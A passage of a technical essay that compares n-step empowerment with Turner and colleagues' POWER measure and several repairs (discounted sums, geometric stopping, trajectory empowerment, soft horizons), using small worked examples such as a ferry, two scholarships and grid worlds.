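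Whether the agent's score settles down as the horizon n grows depends on the lengths of the loops in the world, meaning the numbers of steps in which an agent can leave a state and return to it. Suppose the world is finite and deterministic and the agent can get from every state to every other. Let d be the greatest common divisor of all the loop lengths, which is 2 for the ferry. Then the states divide into d groups, and each step takes the agent from one group to the next in a fixed cycle. When n is large, the agent can reach every state in one of the groups in exactly n steps, and no state outside that group. As n increases, the score cycles through the logarithms of the group sizes, so it settles down only if all the groups are the same size.

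A chess knight, for example, always moves to a square of the other colour. An ordinary board has 32 squares of each colour, so at long horizons the knight's empowerment is exactly 5 bits wherever it stands. A 5-by-5 board has 13 squares of one colour and 12 of the other, so the knight's empowerment keeps alternating between 3.70 and 3.58 bits as the horizon grows.

A waiting action removes the oscillation. Waiting is a loop of length 1, so d must be 1, and there is only one group. If the ferry can stay put for a day, it can be in any of the three places after two days, and every state scores 1.58 bits from then on. The agent only needs to be able to wait in one state, although the scores may then take longer to settle. In the maze, walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so it could wait even without an action for staying put. Anthony and colleagues avoided the problem by counting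 the nodes reachable within n steps instead of those reachable in exactly n steps.

Turner and colleagues are right about the original definition, but the fault they identify seems the least serious of the long-horizon faults because it is easy to fix. If the agent can wait, the set of states it can reach never shrinks as n increases, so in a finite deterministic world the score always settles at log₂ |R(s)|. But this score is the same in every state of a reversible world, and it never rises as the agent moves through an irreversible one.

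### Noise and death

The small world with a dead state, from Jung and colleagues, is a noisy one with three states and two actions. State 3 is the dead state, and state 2 is the neighbour from which the agent can enter it or stay out. Converted to bits, their results at five horizons are:

| Horizon | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.77 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 1.12 | 1 | 0 |
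| 3 steps | 1.07 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 steps | 1.04 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 steps | 1.01 | 1 | 0 |

State 3 scores zero and state 2 scores 1 bit at every horizon, so only state 1's score depends on the horizon. State 1 scores less than state 2 at one step, because its actions have overlapping outcomes, but it scores more at every longer horizon. An agent choosing between them would pick state 2 with a horizon of one step and state 1 with a horizon of two or more.

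The score of state 1 also falls after two steps, which can't happen in a deterministic world where the agent can wait. Accumulating noise is probably part of the reason. The action meant to keep the agent in state 1 works nine times in ten, and it never brings the agent back from the other two states. After five tries, the agent is still in state 1 only 59% of the time.

Noise can also make empowerment nearly equal across states. Suppose a gust of wind has a 10% chance at each step of carrying the agent to a random cell of its maze. After 50 steps, the chance that no gust has occurred is about 0.5%. The agent's starting cell then makes almost no difference to where it ends up, so all cells have nearly the same 50-step empowerment. The agent still has some control through its last few actions, but the amount is about the same for every starting cell.

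A constant risk of death scales down the empowerment of every living state by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. If an agent has a 1% chance of dying at each step whatever it does, its n-step empowerment is what it would have been without the risk, multiplied by the chance of surviving n steps. That chance is 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500. As the horizon grows, the scores of all the living states approach zero, which is the score of the dead state.

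### Choosing a horizon in practice

Limits on computation often determine the horizon. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten and about 95 trillion of twenty. Jung and colleagues, who typically used horizons of three or five steps, note that the computing time for each round of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm grows with the square of the number of sequences. In a deterministic world, there's no need to list the sequences, because it's enough to track which states the agent can reach. But in noisy worlds, the amount of computation leads researchers to use short horizons, whether or not those suit the agent.

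An agent can look further ahead by dropping most of the action sequences. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv keep a limited number of the sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extend them from their end points, and repeat. They report that this allows a much longer horizon. According to Salge and colleagues, a little noise helps because it favours sequences that end far apart. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells contribute as much to empowerment as two that lead to opposite ends of the maze.

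Anthony thinks that many situations have a natural horizon, but that it is hard to know in advance and may differ between an agent's tasks. For an unknown world, Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest possible horizon and increasing it only if the agent finds nothing it can influence. This takes little computation and avoids flat landscapes, but the agent can still be short-sighted. In the two-room world, it would stop at a horizon of one step. It could then reach five cells from the middle of a room and three from the middle of the corridor, so it would choose the room, although the corridor is closer to everything else.

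## What does empowerment miss by looking only at the final state?

Empowerment at horizon n depends only on where the agent can be at step n. Turner and colleagues' second counterexample shows that two states can have the same empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way.

Their example is a small diagram, which can be retold as a story. Suppose a graduate holds one of two scholarships, P or Q. Either one pays for a year in Lisbon or Oslo, and afterwards she works as a nurse or a teacher for the rest of her life. With P, Lisbon leads only to nursing and Oslo only to teaching. With Q, she can take either job after either city. Her state at any time includes her current position but not how she got there.

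With either scholarship, she can be in either of two cities after one year and in either of two jobs after two or more years, so P and Q both have an empowerment of exactly 1 bit at every horizon. But P allows two paths and Q allows four. Letting her wait fixes the parity problem, but P and Q still have equal empowerment, because with either scholarship she could then be in any of five states after two years.

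The two extra paths are worth something to her. Suppose each city and each job has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and she learns all four rewards before she chooses. Her total reward counts one year in the city and one year in the job, with no discounting. With Q, she takes the better city and the better job. The better of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so she can expect a total of 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3.

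With P, there is an even chance that the better city leads to the better job, in which case she gets both. Otherwise she has to give up one of them, and she gives up whichever costs her less. The smaller of the two differences is 1/5 on average, so her expected total is

4/3 − ½ × 1/5 = 37/30

This is about 1.23, compared with 1.33 with Q. The gap is small on average but can be large for particular rewards. In the case Turner and colleagues describe, one early state and the late state on the other path each have a reward of 1, and every other state has 0. If those two states are Lisbon and teaching, she gets a total of 2 with Q and 1 with P.

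### Weighing early rewards against late ones

With P, the graduate may have to trade a good year abroad against a good career, and how she should do so depends on how much she discounts the future. The reward of the city arrives after one step, so it counts for γ times its value. The reward of the job arrives at every step after that, so in total it counts for γ² + γ³ + …, or γ²/(1 − γ), times its value. Rescaled so that the weights add up to 1, the value of a path is

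(1 − γ) × city + γ × job

Suppose Lisbon is worth 0.8, Oslo 0.3, nursing 0.2 and teaching 0.9. With P, she should go to Lisbon and become a nurse if γ is below about 0.42, and go to Oslo and become a teacher if it is above. With Q, she should go to Lisbon and become a teacher whatever γ is.

The n-step formula can't represent this trade-off. A horizon of one step puts all the weight on the city, and any longer horizon puts all of it on the job. The link between the two choices is a disadvantage only if both have weight, and no horizon gives weight to both. The discounted sum over many horizons that Schneider and colleagues propose doesn't help either, because P and Q tie at each horizon and therefore in the sum.

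The objection is weaker against an agent that plans ahead and adds up the empowerment of the states it visits. Once the graduate is in Lisbon, her empowerment is 0 bits with P, because only one job is open to her, and 1 bit with Q, so such an agent would prefer Q. An agent that compares only the scores of P and Q themselves, as the greedy pole-balancing controller would, would rate them equally.

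### POWER

Turner and colleagues' alternative starts from what an agent could gain. For a reward function R, let V*(s, γ) be the optimal value of state s, which is the largest discounted sum of rewards that any policy can expect from there. POWER averages this over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front makes the weights on all later steps add up to 1, as in the graduate's case, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if rewards do. With independent uniform rewards, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent gets whatever reward that state has. If the agent can settle either in its current state or in one other, the current state has a POWER of 2/3.

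For the two scholarships, the formula gives:

| Discount factor γ | POWER of P | POWER of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 0.665 | 0.667 |
| approaching 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Q is better than P at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The difference is largest at 0.5, where the city and the job count equally, and disappears at 0 and 1. When γ is close to 0, almost only the city counts, and both scholarships offer the same two cities. When γ is close to 1, one year abroad is negligible next to a lifetime of work, so an agent that doesn't discount gains nothing from the extra paths. Empowerment rates P and Q as equal, which is therefore correct only at these two extremes.

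Everything the agent can do from P has a counterpart from Q, and Q has two further paths, so Turner and colleagues' theorem about states whose futures include a copy of another state's futures applies. Any bounded distribution of rewards can be rearranged by reshuffling which states get which rewards. If one arrangement gives P more POWER than Q, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces an arrangement that gives Q more POWER than P. The arrangements in which P has more POWER therefore never outnumber those in which Q does. This is the sense in which Q has at least as much POWER for "most" distributions. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, reshuffling doesn't change the distribution, and Q has strictly more POWER whenever γ is between 0 and 1.

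A state with more POWER can be the worse choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with 2/3. For two-thirds of reward functions, the second is better, because it is on the direct route to two of the three places where the agent might want to end up.

### The limit as γ approaches 1

POWER always converges as γ approaches 1, while n-step empowerment doesn't always converge as n grows. In a finite world, the rescaled value of any fixed policy changes smoothly with γ, and its rate of change stays bounded as γ approaches 1. Choosing the best policy and averaging over reward functions both preserve that bound, so POWER must converge too. Its limit is the best long-run average reward the agent could obtain, averaged over reward functions.

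The ferry's empowerment alternates between 0 and 1, but its POWER is nearly the same at the harbour and at an island when γ is close to 1. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) at the harbour and (1/2 + 2γ/3)/(1 + γ) at an island. At γ = 0.9, these are 0.588 and 0.579. The harbour's is slightly higher because the captain chooses an island a day sooner. As γ approaches 1, both approach 7/12, or about 0.583, because a one-day delay no longer matters.

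But as γ approaches 1, the map of POWER over a maze becomes flat, which is the same drawback that empowerment has at a very long horizon. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. Neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and not at all in the limit.

POWER can distinguish such states only if the discount factor is below 1. Choosing a discount factor seems less arbitrary than choosing n, because Turner and colleagues treat it as the agent's own, part of the description of what the agent is trying to do, whereas nothing in an ordinary decision problem corresponds to n. Anyone computing a real person's POWER would still have to estimate that person's discount factor.

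### Choosing a distribution of rewards

Empowerment needs only a list of actions, a list of observations and the probabilities that connect them. POWER also needs a distribution of reward functions, and its value depends on that distribution. Turner and colleagues note that even a state the agent can never leave has the highest possible POWER if every reward function in the distribution gives reward only there.

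The scholarships show how much the distribution of rewards can matter even when each reward on its own is uniform between 0 and 1. With one year in the city and one in the job, as before, Q is worth 4/3 on average in all the cases below. If people like nursing exactly as much as Lisbon, and teaching exactly as much as Oslo, P is also worth 4/3 on average and the freedom to mix adds nothing. If they instead like nursing exactly as much as Oslo, and teaching exactly as much as Lisbon, the two paths open to P always have the same total reward, so P is worth only 1 on average. Q's advantage is therefore 0 in the first case, 1/3 in the second, and 1/10 if people's tastes in cities and jobs are independent.

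Averaging over goals requires a way of weighting them, and someone could choose goals that reward an agent for being unable to do things. A listener raised this objection when Turner gave a short talk on power in 2020. Turner answered that in a world with finitely many states, one can treat all states alike by making their rewards independent and identically distributed, without knowing much about which goals are reasonable. He conceded that the neutral choice was less clear for utility functions in general, since there are infinitely many.

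The result of treating all states alike also depends on what counts as a separate state. Suppose each state included a complete record of the agent's past actions, and each record had its own independent reward. If the agent always had the same number of actions, the possible futures from every state would form identical branching trees, so all states would have the same POWER. P and Q would have equal POWER because two actions that both lead from Lisbon to nursing would produce different records. Similarly, empowerment is the same in every state if the agent senses every action.

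One could reply that hardly anyone has goals about such records, so a sensible distribution would ignore them. Choosing that distribution then requires a substantive judgement about what people might plausibly want, though this is a much weaker judgement than saying what a particular person does want.

### Power that the agent doesn't know how to use

POWER also assumes optimal play. If the winning number of a lottery is already fixed, some policy buys the winning ticket, and the optimal value for the goal of being rich assumes the agent follows that policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it seems wrong to say their reader has the power to win the lottery. Empowerment has the same problem, because it also takes a maximum over everything the agent could do from a known state. In the example with 100 actions, of which only one leads to the second state, the agent has a full bit of empowerment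 even if it doesn't know which action that is.

In his talk, TurnTrout gave a more violent example, in which a person faces a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. He suggested that there is probably some bizarre series of twitches that would incapacitate the soldiers if they saw it, since human brains aren't secure systems. An optimal policy would begin with those twitches and then achieve its goals, so the person's average optimal value stays high. Whether or not such twitches exist, nobody could find them in time, so the person has almost no power in the ordinary sense.

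The remedy is to measure how well a particular decision-maker would do. Turner and colleagues introduce a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy, which they describe informally as the best one the agent knows about. For γ below 1, the suboptimal version of POWER is

POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E [ V_pol(s′, γ) ]

where s′ is the state that follows when the agent acts on that policy in s, and V_pol is the value it then obtains by continuing with it. The average again runs over reward functions, as well as over chance. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

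They illustrate it with an agent that has an astronomically large number of actions. From the start, half of them lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying things will soon find three of the five final states, but it will almost certainly never find the two that each depend on a single action. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the values are:

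| What the agent knows | Start | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three of the final states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The bottom row shows ordinary POWER, where right is better than left. For the agent that knows three routes, left is better, because going right leaves it with only one outcome it can bring about on purpose. One-step empowerment, like ordinary POWER, is higher on the right, at 1.58 bits compared with 1 bit on the left.

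The first column also shows that an agent can gain power by learning, without moving. This fits common sense better than the original definition does. Teaching someone to swim increases what she can do, but the original definition doesn't count this as a gain because the optimal policy for her body already included swimming.

Pol is hard to specify. After the talk, Ben Pace asked how one would decide which plans a human could find. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited history of observations, or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer yet. Daniel Filan pointed out that a trained system often has no separate slot for a goal, so it may not be clear what it would do with a different one. Turner agreed that this would be a serious problem for implementing the measure, but defended the measure as a conceptual tool. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving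 AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) likewise bases its measure of human capability on a model of how people with limited rationality would pursue each goal.

### Counting whole paths

Turner and colleagues also suggest a fix for empowerment, which is to use the capacity from actions to the whole sequence of states instead of just the final state, and to restrict the agent to stationary policies, which always choose in the same way in the same state. P would then have 1 bit for its two paths, and Q would have 2 bits for its four.

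The original formula gives the same numbers at a horizon of two steps if the state includes a record of the places visited. If the graduate remembers her year abroad, a nurse who lived in Lisbon and a nurse who lived in Oslo are in different states, and Q can lead to four such states but P to only two. So the fault depends partly on what the state is defined to include.

Turner and colleagues still think that POWER suits Markov decision processes better, because it is defined using optimal value. Trajectory empowerment would rank Q above P, but it would assign 2 bits to Q at any discount factor, even for someone so patient that a single year abroad makes no difference to her.

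## Can discounting or another definition repair these faults?

N-step empowerment has four faults that a better definition might repair. With a short horizon, it leaves out options that lie further off (short sight). With a long one, it gives nearly every state the same score (a flat landscape). In some worlds, the score does not converge as the horizon grows (a missing limit). At any horizon, the score leaves out everything that happens before the last step (blindness to the path). The small worlds used so far are convenient for testing the proposed repairs.

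### Adding up many horizons

Schneider and colleagues avoid choosing a single horizon by adding up empowerment over many, with less weight on the longer ones:

D(s) = Σ λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(s), for k = 0, 1, …, H

They call this discounted empowerment. The factor λ is at most 1, and H is the length of an episode (one run of the task). They distinguish λ, which weights the horizons inside a state's score, from the planning discount γ, which weights the scores of the states the agent visits. In their experiments, they set λ to 0.95 and γ to 0.99.

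With this sum, the agent can be more or less short-sighted, depending on λ. For example, the room that the agent can open with a key adds to its empowerment only at horizons of eleven steps or more. If the sum is infinite, those horizons carry a share λ¹⁰ of the total weight, which is 60% at λ = 0.95 but only 0.1% at λ = 0.5.

The sum also keeps a bias towards what is near. In the world with two rooms and a corridor, the middle of the corridor has more empowerment than the middle of a room at horizons of eight to seventeen steps, but the middle of a room has the higher sum at every λ. Its lead is 3.97 bits at λ = 0.95 and approaches 2.93 bits as λ approaches 1. This happens because the logarithm shrinks differences between large counts more than differences between small ones. After three steps, the agent can be in any of 22 cells if it started in the room and 7 if it started in the corridor,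 a gap of 1.65 bits. After eleven steps, the counts are 34 for the room and 59 for the corridor, a bigger difference in cells but a gap of only 0.80 bits. Closeness centrality adds up the counts themselves and ranks the corridor higher.

The sum does better against flat landscapes. Suppose the world is finite and deterministic, and the agent can wait and can get from any state to any other. From some horizon N onwards, every state's empowerment is log₂ |S|, so those terms cancel when one compares two states:

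D(s) − D(u) = Σ λⁿ⁻¹ ( Eₙ(s) − Eₙ(u) ), for n = 1, …, N − 1

The number of terms is fixed, so as λ approaches 1 the difference approaches the plain sum of the gaps, which is usually not zero. An agent that compares values of D therefore still has a reason to prefer some states to others.

However, multiplying D by 1 − λ, so that the weights add up to 1, shrinks the differences by the same factor. At λ = 0.99, the room's lead over the corridor is then only 0.03 bits, in scores of about 5.7. The ranking stays the same, but a task reward or sampling error in the estimated scores could easily outweigh such a small gap.

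Discounting helps less with steps the agent can't undo. Suppose the traveller with one coin needs one step to buy a ticket and one more to reach any of the ten places in a town. If λ is above 0.64, keeping the coin scores higher than holding a ticket, so she doesn't buy one. If λ is lower, she buys a ticket but never uses it, because boarding the train would reduce the number of states she can reach from 11 to 10 at every horizon.

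Discounting removes the oscillation. The ferry's empowerment alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, … at the harbour and 0, 1, 0, 1, … at an island. The infinite discounted sums are 1/(1 − λ²) for the harbour and λ/(1 − λ²) for an island. The harbour's sum is larger by 1/(1 + λ) bits at every λ below 1, and both rescaled sums approach half a bit as λ approaches 1.

A similar argument covers every finite deterministic world. The set of states the agent can be in after n + 1 steps depends only on the set it can be in after n steps. There are finitely many such sets, so the sequence of sets eventually cycles, and the rescaled sum approaches the average over one cycle. If the sum stops at H, some of the oscillation remains. For example, at λ = 0.95, the harbour's lead is 0.61 bits with 33 terms and 0.41 bits with 32.

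As the scholarships P and Q showed, the sum is still blind to the path.

Schneider and colleagues tested discounted empowerment in the grid world with the nearly uniform 32-step map, where the agent could move in four directions or wait, and had 32 steps to reach a goal. They first trained an agent with each cell's score as its reward, then trained the same agent to reach a particular goal. If the first stage was useful, the agent should learn to reach the goal faster than one that starts from scratch.

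They ran the second stage for all 167 possible goals, with five random seeds each, using two simple learning algorithms, REINFORCE and a basic actor-critic method. This made 835 runs per algorithm. Agents that first trained on empowerment learned faster. With REINFORCE, performance was sensitive to the horizon n, and the benefit was smaller when n was very short or too long. Performance was largely insensitive to λ, so they kept λ at 0.95 throughout. As the two-room world suggests, this might be because changing λ only shifts weight between horizons, and the ranking of two states can stay the same however the weight shifts.

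The gains were weaker with stronger algorithms. PPO, a widely used one, showed no clear improvement. DQN learned faster and ended up somewhat better, but the difference was small. The paper suggests that training on empowerment may mainly make learning less erratic, which PPO and DQN already do by other means. The experiments also included a noisy grid, where the agent slipped sideways 20% of the time, but those runs used five-step empowerment instead of the discounted sum. The experiments therefore support the modest claim that, in a deterministic grid, the discounted sum saves the designer from searching for a good n.

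### Stopping at a random time

Ji and colleagues replace the fixed horizon with a geometric stopping time, a random end point at which the process stops with the same probability at each step. If τ is the stopping time, then

P(τ = t) = (1 − γ) γᵗ, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The average stopping time is γ/(1 − γ), which is one step at γ = 0.5 and 19 steps at γ = 0.95. Their agent chooses a skill Z, which is a policy that can respond to what the agent sees. Its score is the capacity from the choice of skill to the state in which the process stops:

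G(s) = max I(Z; S(τ) | S₀ = s)

This suits an agent that must be ready for something that could happen at any moment, such as a doctor on call who is equally likely to get a call in any minute.

The two kinds of discounting are closely related. In a deterministic world,

G(s) ≤ (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Eₜ(s)

where the right-hand side is the rescaled discounted sum with λ = γ, multiplied by γ. G can be lower for two reasons. The sum allows a different plan for each horizon, whereas one skill has to serve for every stopping time. And the final state doesn't reveal how many steps the agent took to get there.

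The ferry example illustrates both reasons. From the harbour, G is γ/(1 + γ), which equals the upper limit and is 0.474 bits at γ = 0.9. From an island, the upper limit is 0.426 bits but G is 0.332 bits. If the ferry is at its starting island when the process stops, it may have left and returned or never left, so its position gives less information about the captain's choice. As γ approaches 1, this ambiguity disappears and both scores approach half a bit.

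As γ approaches 1, G approaches a limit in every finite world, including noisy ones. Ji and colleagues prove that the best skills are extreme points of the set of distributions the agent can produce, so we need only consider policies that always take the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these, and the distribution of the final state under each one approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, so the capacity does too.

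But the landscape flattens as γ approaches 1. If an agent takes the shortest path to a cell d steps away and waits there, the probability that it is in that cell when the process stops is γᵈ. For a cell ten steps away, this is 60% at γ = 0.95 and 99% at γ = 0.999. In a maze where the agent can wait and can reach every cell, every cell's score therefore approaches log₂ |S|, however far it is from the others.

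P and Q still tie, at γ bits each. With probability 1 − γ, the process stops at once, before the graduate's choice has any effect. Otherwise it stops while she is in a city or in a job. With P, either one reveals which of the two paths she chose, which is 1 bit. With Q, she can choose the city and the job independently, but the process stops in only one of them, so the final state again reveals 1 bit. If the earliest possible stop were after the first step instead of at time zero, both would score 1 bit. Ji and colleagues give a general formula of this kind, in which K skills that lead to K separate permanent states yield γ log₂ K bits.

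An experiment with doorways shows the effect of γ. G was computed for every cell of an 8-by-8 grid containing walls with a narrow opening. At γ = 0.5, the high scores were at a centrally placed door and in the middle of each half of the room. At γ = 0.95, the high scores followed the position of the door.

A doorway has an advantage when the agent has more time, because skills that lead into different halves separate at the first step. From deep inside one half, all the skills that lead into the other half share a route to the door. If the process stops on that route, we can't tell from the agent's position which skill it was using.

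The scores in this experiment are approximate because even a 5-by-5 grid with five actions has up to 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, deterministic policies, which is too many to check. The researchers found candidate skills by drawing random rewards and computing the best behaviour for each, then computed the best way of choosing among the candidates. This method can underestimate G but not overestimate it.

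In another of their grids, a key at the end of a hallway opened up areas that the agent couldn't otherwise enter. With γ = 0.99, the agent fetched the key and carried it to the middle of the grid, where G was highest. The long timescale let the agent recognise the key's value as a tool, which it would have missed with a short horizon.

Somebody still has to choose that timescale. Ji and colleagues say that the discount factor sets it, and in the doorway experiment the discount factor changed which cells were best. The advantage of γ over n is that an agent that already has a discount factor needs no separate horizon, because Ji and colleagues use the same γ for the stopping time and for adding up the scores of the states the agent visits.

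### Counting whole paths

Trajectory empowerment separates P from Q because it takes in the whole path. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version over T steps, based on directed information:

F(s) = max Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁), for t = 1, …, T

With P, the first term is 1 bit for the city and the second is zero, because the city already determines the job. With Q, the job adds a second bit.

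Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that F is never lower than the open-loop form or the form that uses only the final state. They call F the most generous measure of the influence available to someone.

Measuring capacity to the whole path can overstate control. If the visitor whose lift takes her to a random landing has to choose a door colour in the lobby, she has no control over where she ends up. But anyone who sees which landing she was on and where she ended up can work out the colour, so the capacity from her choice to the whole path is 1 bit, even without feedback.

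A bigger difficulty is that the score keeps growing with the horizon T. Its upper limit is T log₂ |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. On an open grid with five actions, each action leads to a different next cell, so T steps give 5ᵀ distinguishable paths, or 2.32 bits per step. An agent that senses every action it takes gets the same score.

An agent in the middle of a sealed 3-by-3 room has an ordinary ten-step empowerment of 3.17 bits, against 7.79 on an open grid. But it can take 985,605 different paths in those ten steps, so its trajectory empowerment is 19.9 bits, against 23.2 on the open grid. With twelve steps instead of ten, the agent in the room would score 23.8 bits.

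The growth has one advantage, which is that the landscape doesn't become flat. In a finite deterministic world where the agent can wait and can reach every state, the number of n-step paths from a state s is eventually close to

c · v(s) · ρⁿ

where c and ρ are the same for all states and v(s) depends on the state. The difference between the scores of two states therefore approaches log₂ (v(s)/v(u)), however long the horizon is. In an empty 10-by-10 room, one of the four central cells stays 3.63 bits ahead of a corner. Relative to the total this is small, since the score grows by about 2.27 bits per step and reaches roughly 227 bits after 100 steps.

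The total grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, but the average per step converges. For the ferry, the average approaches half a bit per day whether it starts from the harbour or from an island. The harbour's lead alternates between 1 bit and 0, so the ranking no longer reverses from one horizon to the next. The objective is still short-sighted, because nothing beyond step T counts.

One could combine the two ideas by discounting the terms of the sum, with a weight of γᵗ⁻¹ for step t. P would then score 1 bit and Q would score 1 + γ bits. The sum would stay finite, the ferry would have the same scores as in the discounted sum over horizons, and distant options would count for less without a sharp cut-off. This combination does better on the four tests than either idea alone, but it still counts distinguishable paths, including all the ways of pacing around a cell. As γ approaches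 1, Q's score also still approaches twice P's, although their POWER becomes equal.

Abel and colleagues extend these feedback-aware measures by generalising directed information so that the periods of the actions and observations may overlap fully, partly or not at all. This makes the measure more flexible, but its user must choose two intervals instead of one horizon. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* reports that feedback-aware empowerment can transfer solutions from a deterministic problem to a noisy and sometimes adversarial version of it. This benefit in noisy worlds is separate from the choice of horizon.

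### Letting the system set the horizon

Another approach is to keep the final state and look for a better way to set the horizon. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, start from how people seem to plan in games, where a player examines a few moves exactly and has only a hazy idea of what follows. Their soft-horizon empowerment therefore combines n steps that the agent plans in detail with m further steps that it only forecasts.

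The method builds on impoverished empowerment, in which the agent keeps only a few action sequences and extends those. The algorithm groups the sequences by outcome and keeps the one in each group that contributes most. In one grid, it reduced 4,096 six-step sequences to four, and one of the four very often went through a doorway. A variant that needs less computation keeps one sequence for each state reached, so the work grows with the number of states instead of sequences. This makes long horizons feasible, but it does not determine which horizon to use.

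For the hazy part, the soft-horizon method averages over everything the agent might do in the last m steps:

p(sₙ₊ₘ | a) = (1/|A|ᵐ) Σ p(sₙ₊ₘ | a, b)

Here a is a sequence of n actions, and the sum runs over all continuations b of m actions. Two sequences with overlapping futures belong to the same strategy. Within each strategy, the agent picks the sequence that contributes most to empowerment over all n + m steps.

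Anthony and colleagues tested this in a game modelled on Pac-Man, with three ghosts chasing the player and nothing to collect. They ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination of n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4. With m = 0, which is ordinary empowerment, planning more steps ahead didn't help the player survive. A position where the player was about to be caught counted as much as a safe one, just as ten pits count as much as ten rooms when the horizon ends at the door. With one forecast step the player survived longer, and it generally survived longer still as m increased.

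A second test shows that the result still depends on the value of m. A box blocks a doorway, and the player has four steps before an unknown task begins. Most people would probably clear the doorway. With m = 3, about 95% of the sequences the player selected pushed the box, either to one side of the doorway or into it. With m = 5, about 93% left the box where it was and put the player next to it. From there the player could reach 38 states, or 5.25 bits, compared with 31 states, or 4.95 bits, after clearing the doorway. The longer forecast made the player keep the choice between left and right open, as the traveller keeps her coin.

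Anthony and colleagues suggest that the soft horizon points towards a way of avoiding a predetermined n, but in these experiments they set both n and m by hand. As a score for states, (n + m)-step empowerment has the other faults too: it becomes flat when n + m is large, it alternates for the ferry, and it gives P and Q the same value. Using the averaged channel as the score would be worse. With n = 1 and m = 1, P would get 1 bit because the choice of city determines the job, while Q, the scholarship that allows more freedom, would get zero because the choice of city doesn't determine the job.

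A system's own dynamics can sometimes supply a timescale. In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) studied linear systems, in which the effects of separate pushes add up. They limited the total power of the control signal and computed the capacity from the signal to the system's final output. With a perfect sensor, this capacity stays finite however long the signal lasts, in both stable and unstable systems.

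In a stable system, this is because the effects of old pushes fade. For a trolley slowed by friction, the time constant is the time in which the effect of a push falls to about 37%. A push three time constants before the end has only 5% as much effect on the final speed as a push at the end, so making the signal longer adds almost nothing. In an unstable system, the effects of early pushes grow, but so do the effects of early noise.

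Tiomkin and colleagues also simulated three systems with time constants of 3, 1.3 and 0.6 seconds, over horizons of up to 10 seconds. Each system's empowerment peaked at a particular horizon, which was shorter for systems with shorter time constants. One could therefore set each system's horizon to the one at which its empowerment peaks.

This works least well where an empowerment maximiser would need it. In a linear system, the starting state shifts the final output by a known amount but doesn't affect the capacity, so every state has the same empowerment and the agent has no basis for preferring one to another. In a deterministic maze where the agent can wait, empowerment never falls as the horizon grows, so it peaks only when the agent can reach every cell, and by then all states have equal empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues suggest treating nonlinear systems as approximately linear around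 each state, which would restore differences between states, but the timescale might then differ between states too. And a time constant describes how long an action's effects last, which may have little to do with how much time a person has or how far ahead she cares.

The horizon has again become a practical problem in work on model predictive control, where a controller plans a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out the first one and plans again. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, compute empowerment along each candidate plan and use it as part or all of the planner's objective. The planning horizon is then also the horizon used to compute empowerment.

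Their controller got a simulated hopping robot back up after a fall without being given that goal, and the robot settled in a crouch. They also tested it on a cart with a pole that started out hanging down, and gave a reward only while the pole was nearly upright. The controller failed with that reward alone. With empowerment alone, it kept the pole upright 76% of the time after an initial swing-up period, and with both, 99% of the time, using one of the four planning methods they tried.

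But Chung and colleagues found the results highly sensitive to the planning horizon, and a longer horizon was not always better. They write that finding an appropriate horizon "remains an open challenge", both for their method and for empowerment-based control in general.

The table compares the repairs on the four faults.

| Repair | Short sight | Flat landscape | Missing limit | Blindness to the path |
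|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum over horizons | Reduced, by an amount that depends on λ | Gaps between states survive, but vanish if the score is rescaled | Repaired after rescaling | Not repaired: P and Q tie |
| Geometric stopping time | Reduced, by an amount that depends on γ | Avoided only while γ is clearly below 1 | Repaired | Not repaired: both score γ bits |
| Trajectory empowerment | Not repaired | Gaps survive, but are small next to the total | The total grows without limit, but the average per step settles | Repaired: 1 bit for P, 2 bits for Q |
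| Discounted trajectory empowerment | Reduced, by an amount that depends on γ | Gaps survive, but vanish if the score is rescaled | Repaired after rescaling | Repaired: 1 bit for P, 1 + γ bits for Q |
| Soft horizon | Reduced, by an amount that depends on m | Not repaired | Not repaired | Not repaired: P and Q tie |
| Timescale set by the system | Depends on how fast effects fade | Not repaired in linear systems or reversible mazes | Repaired in the linear systems studied | Not repaired: only the final output counts |

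## How has empowerment been used as an objective for helping people?

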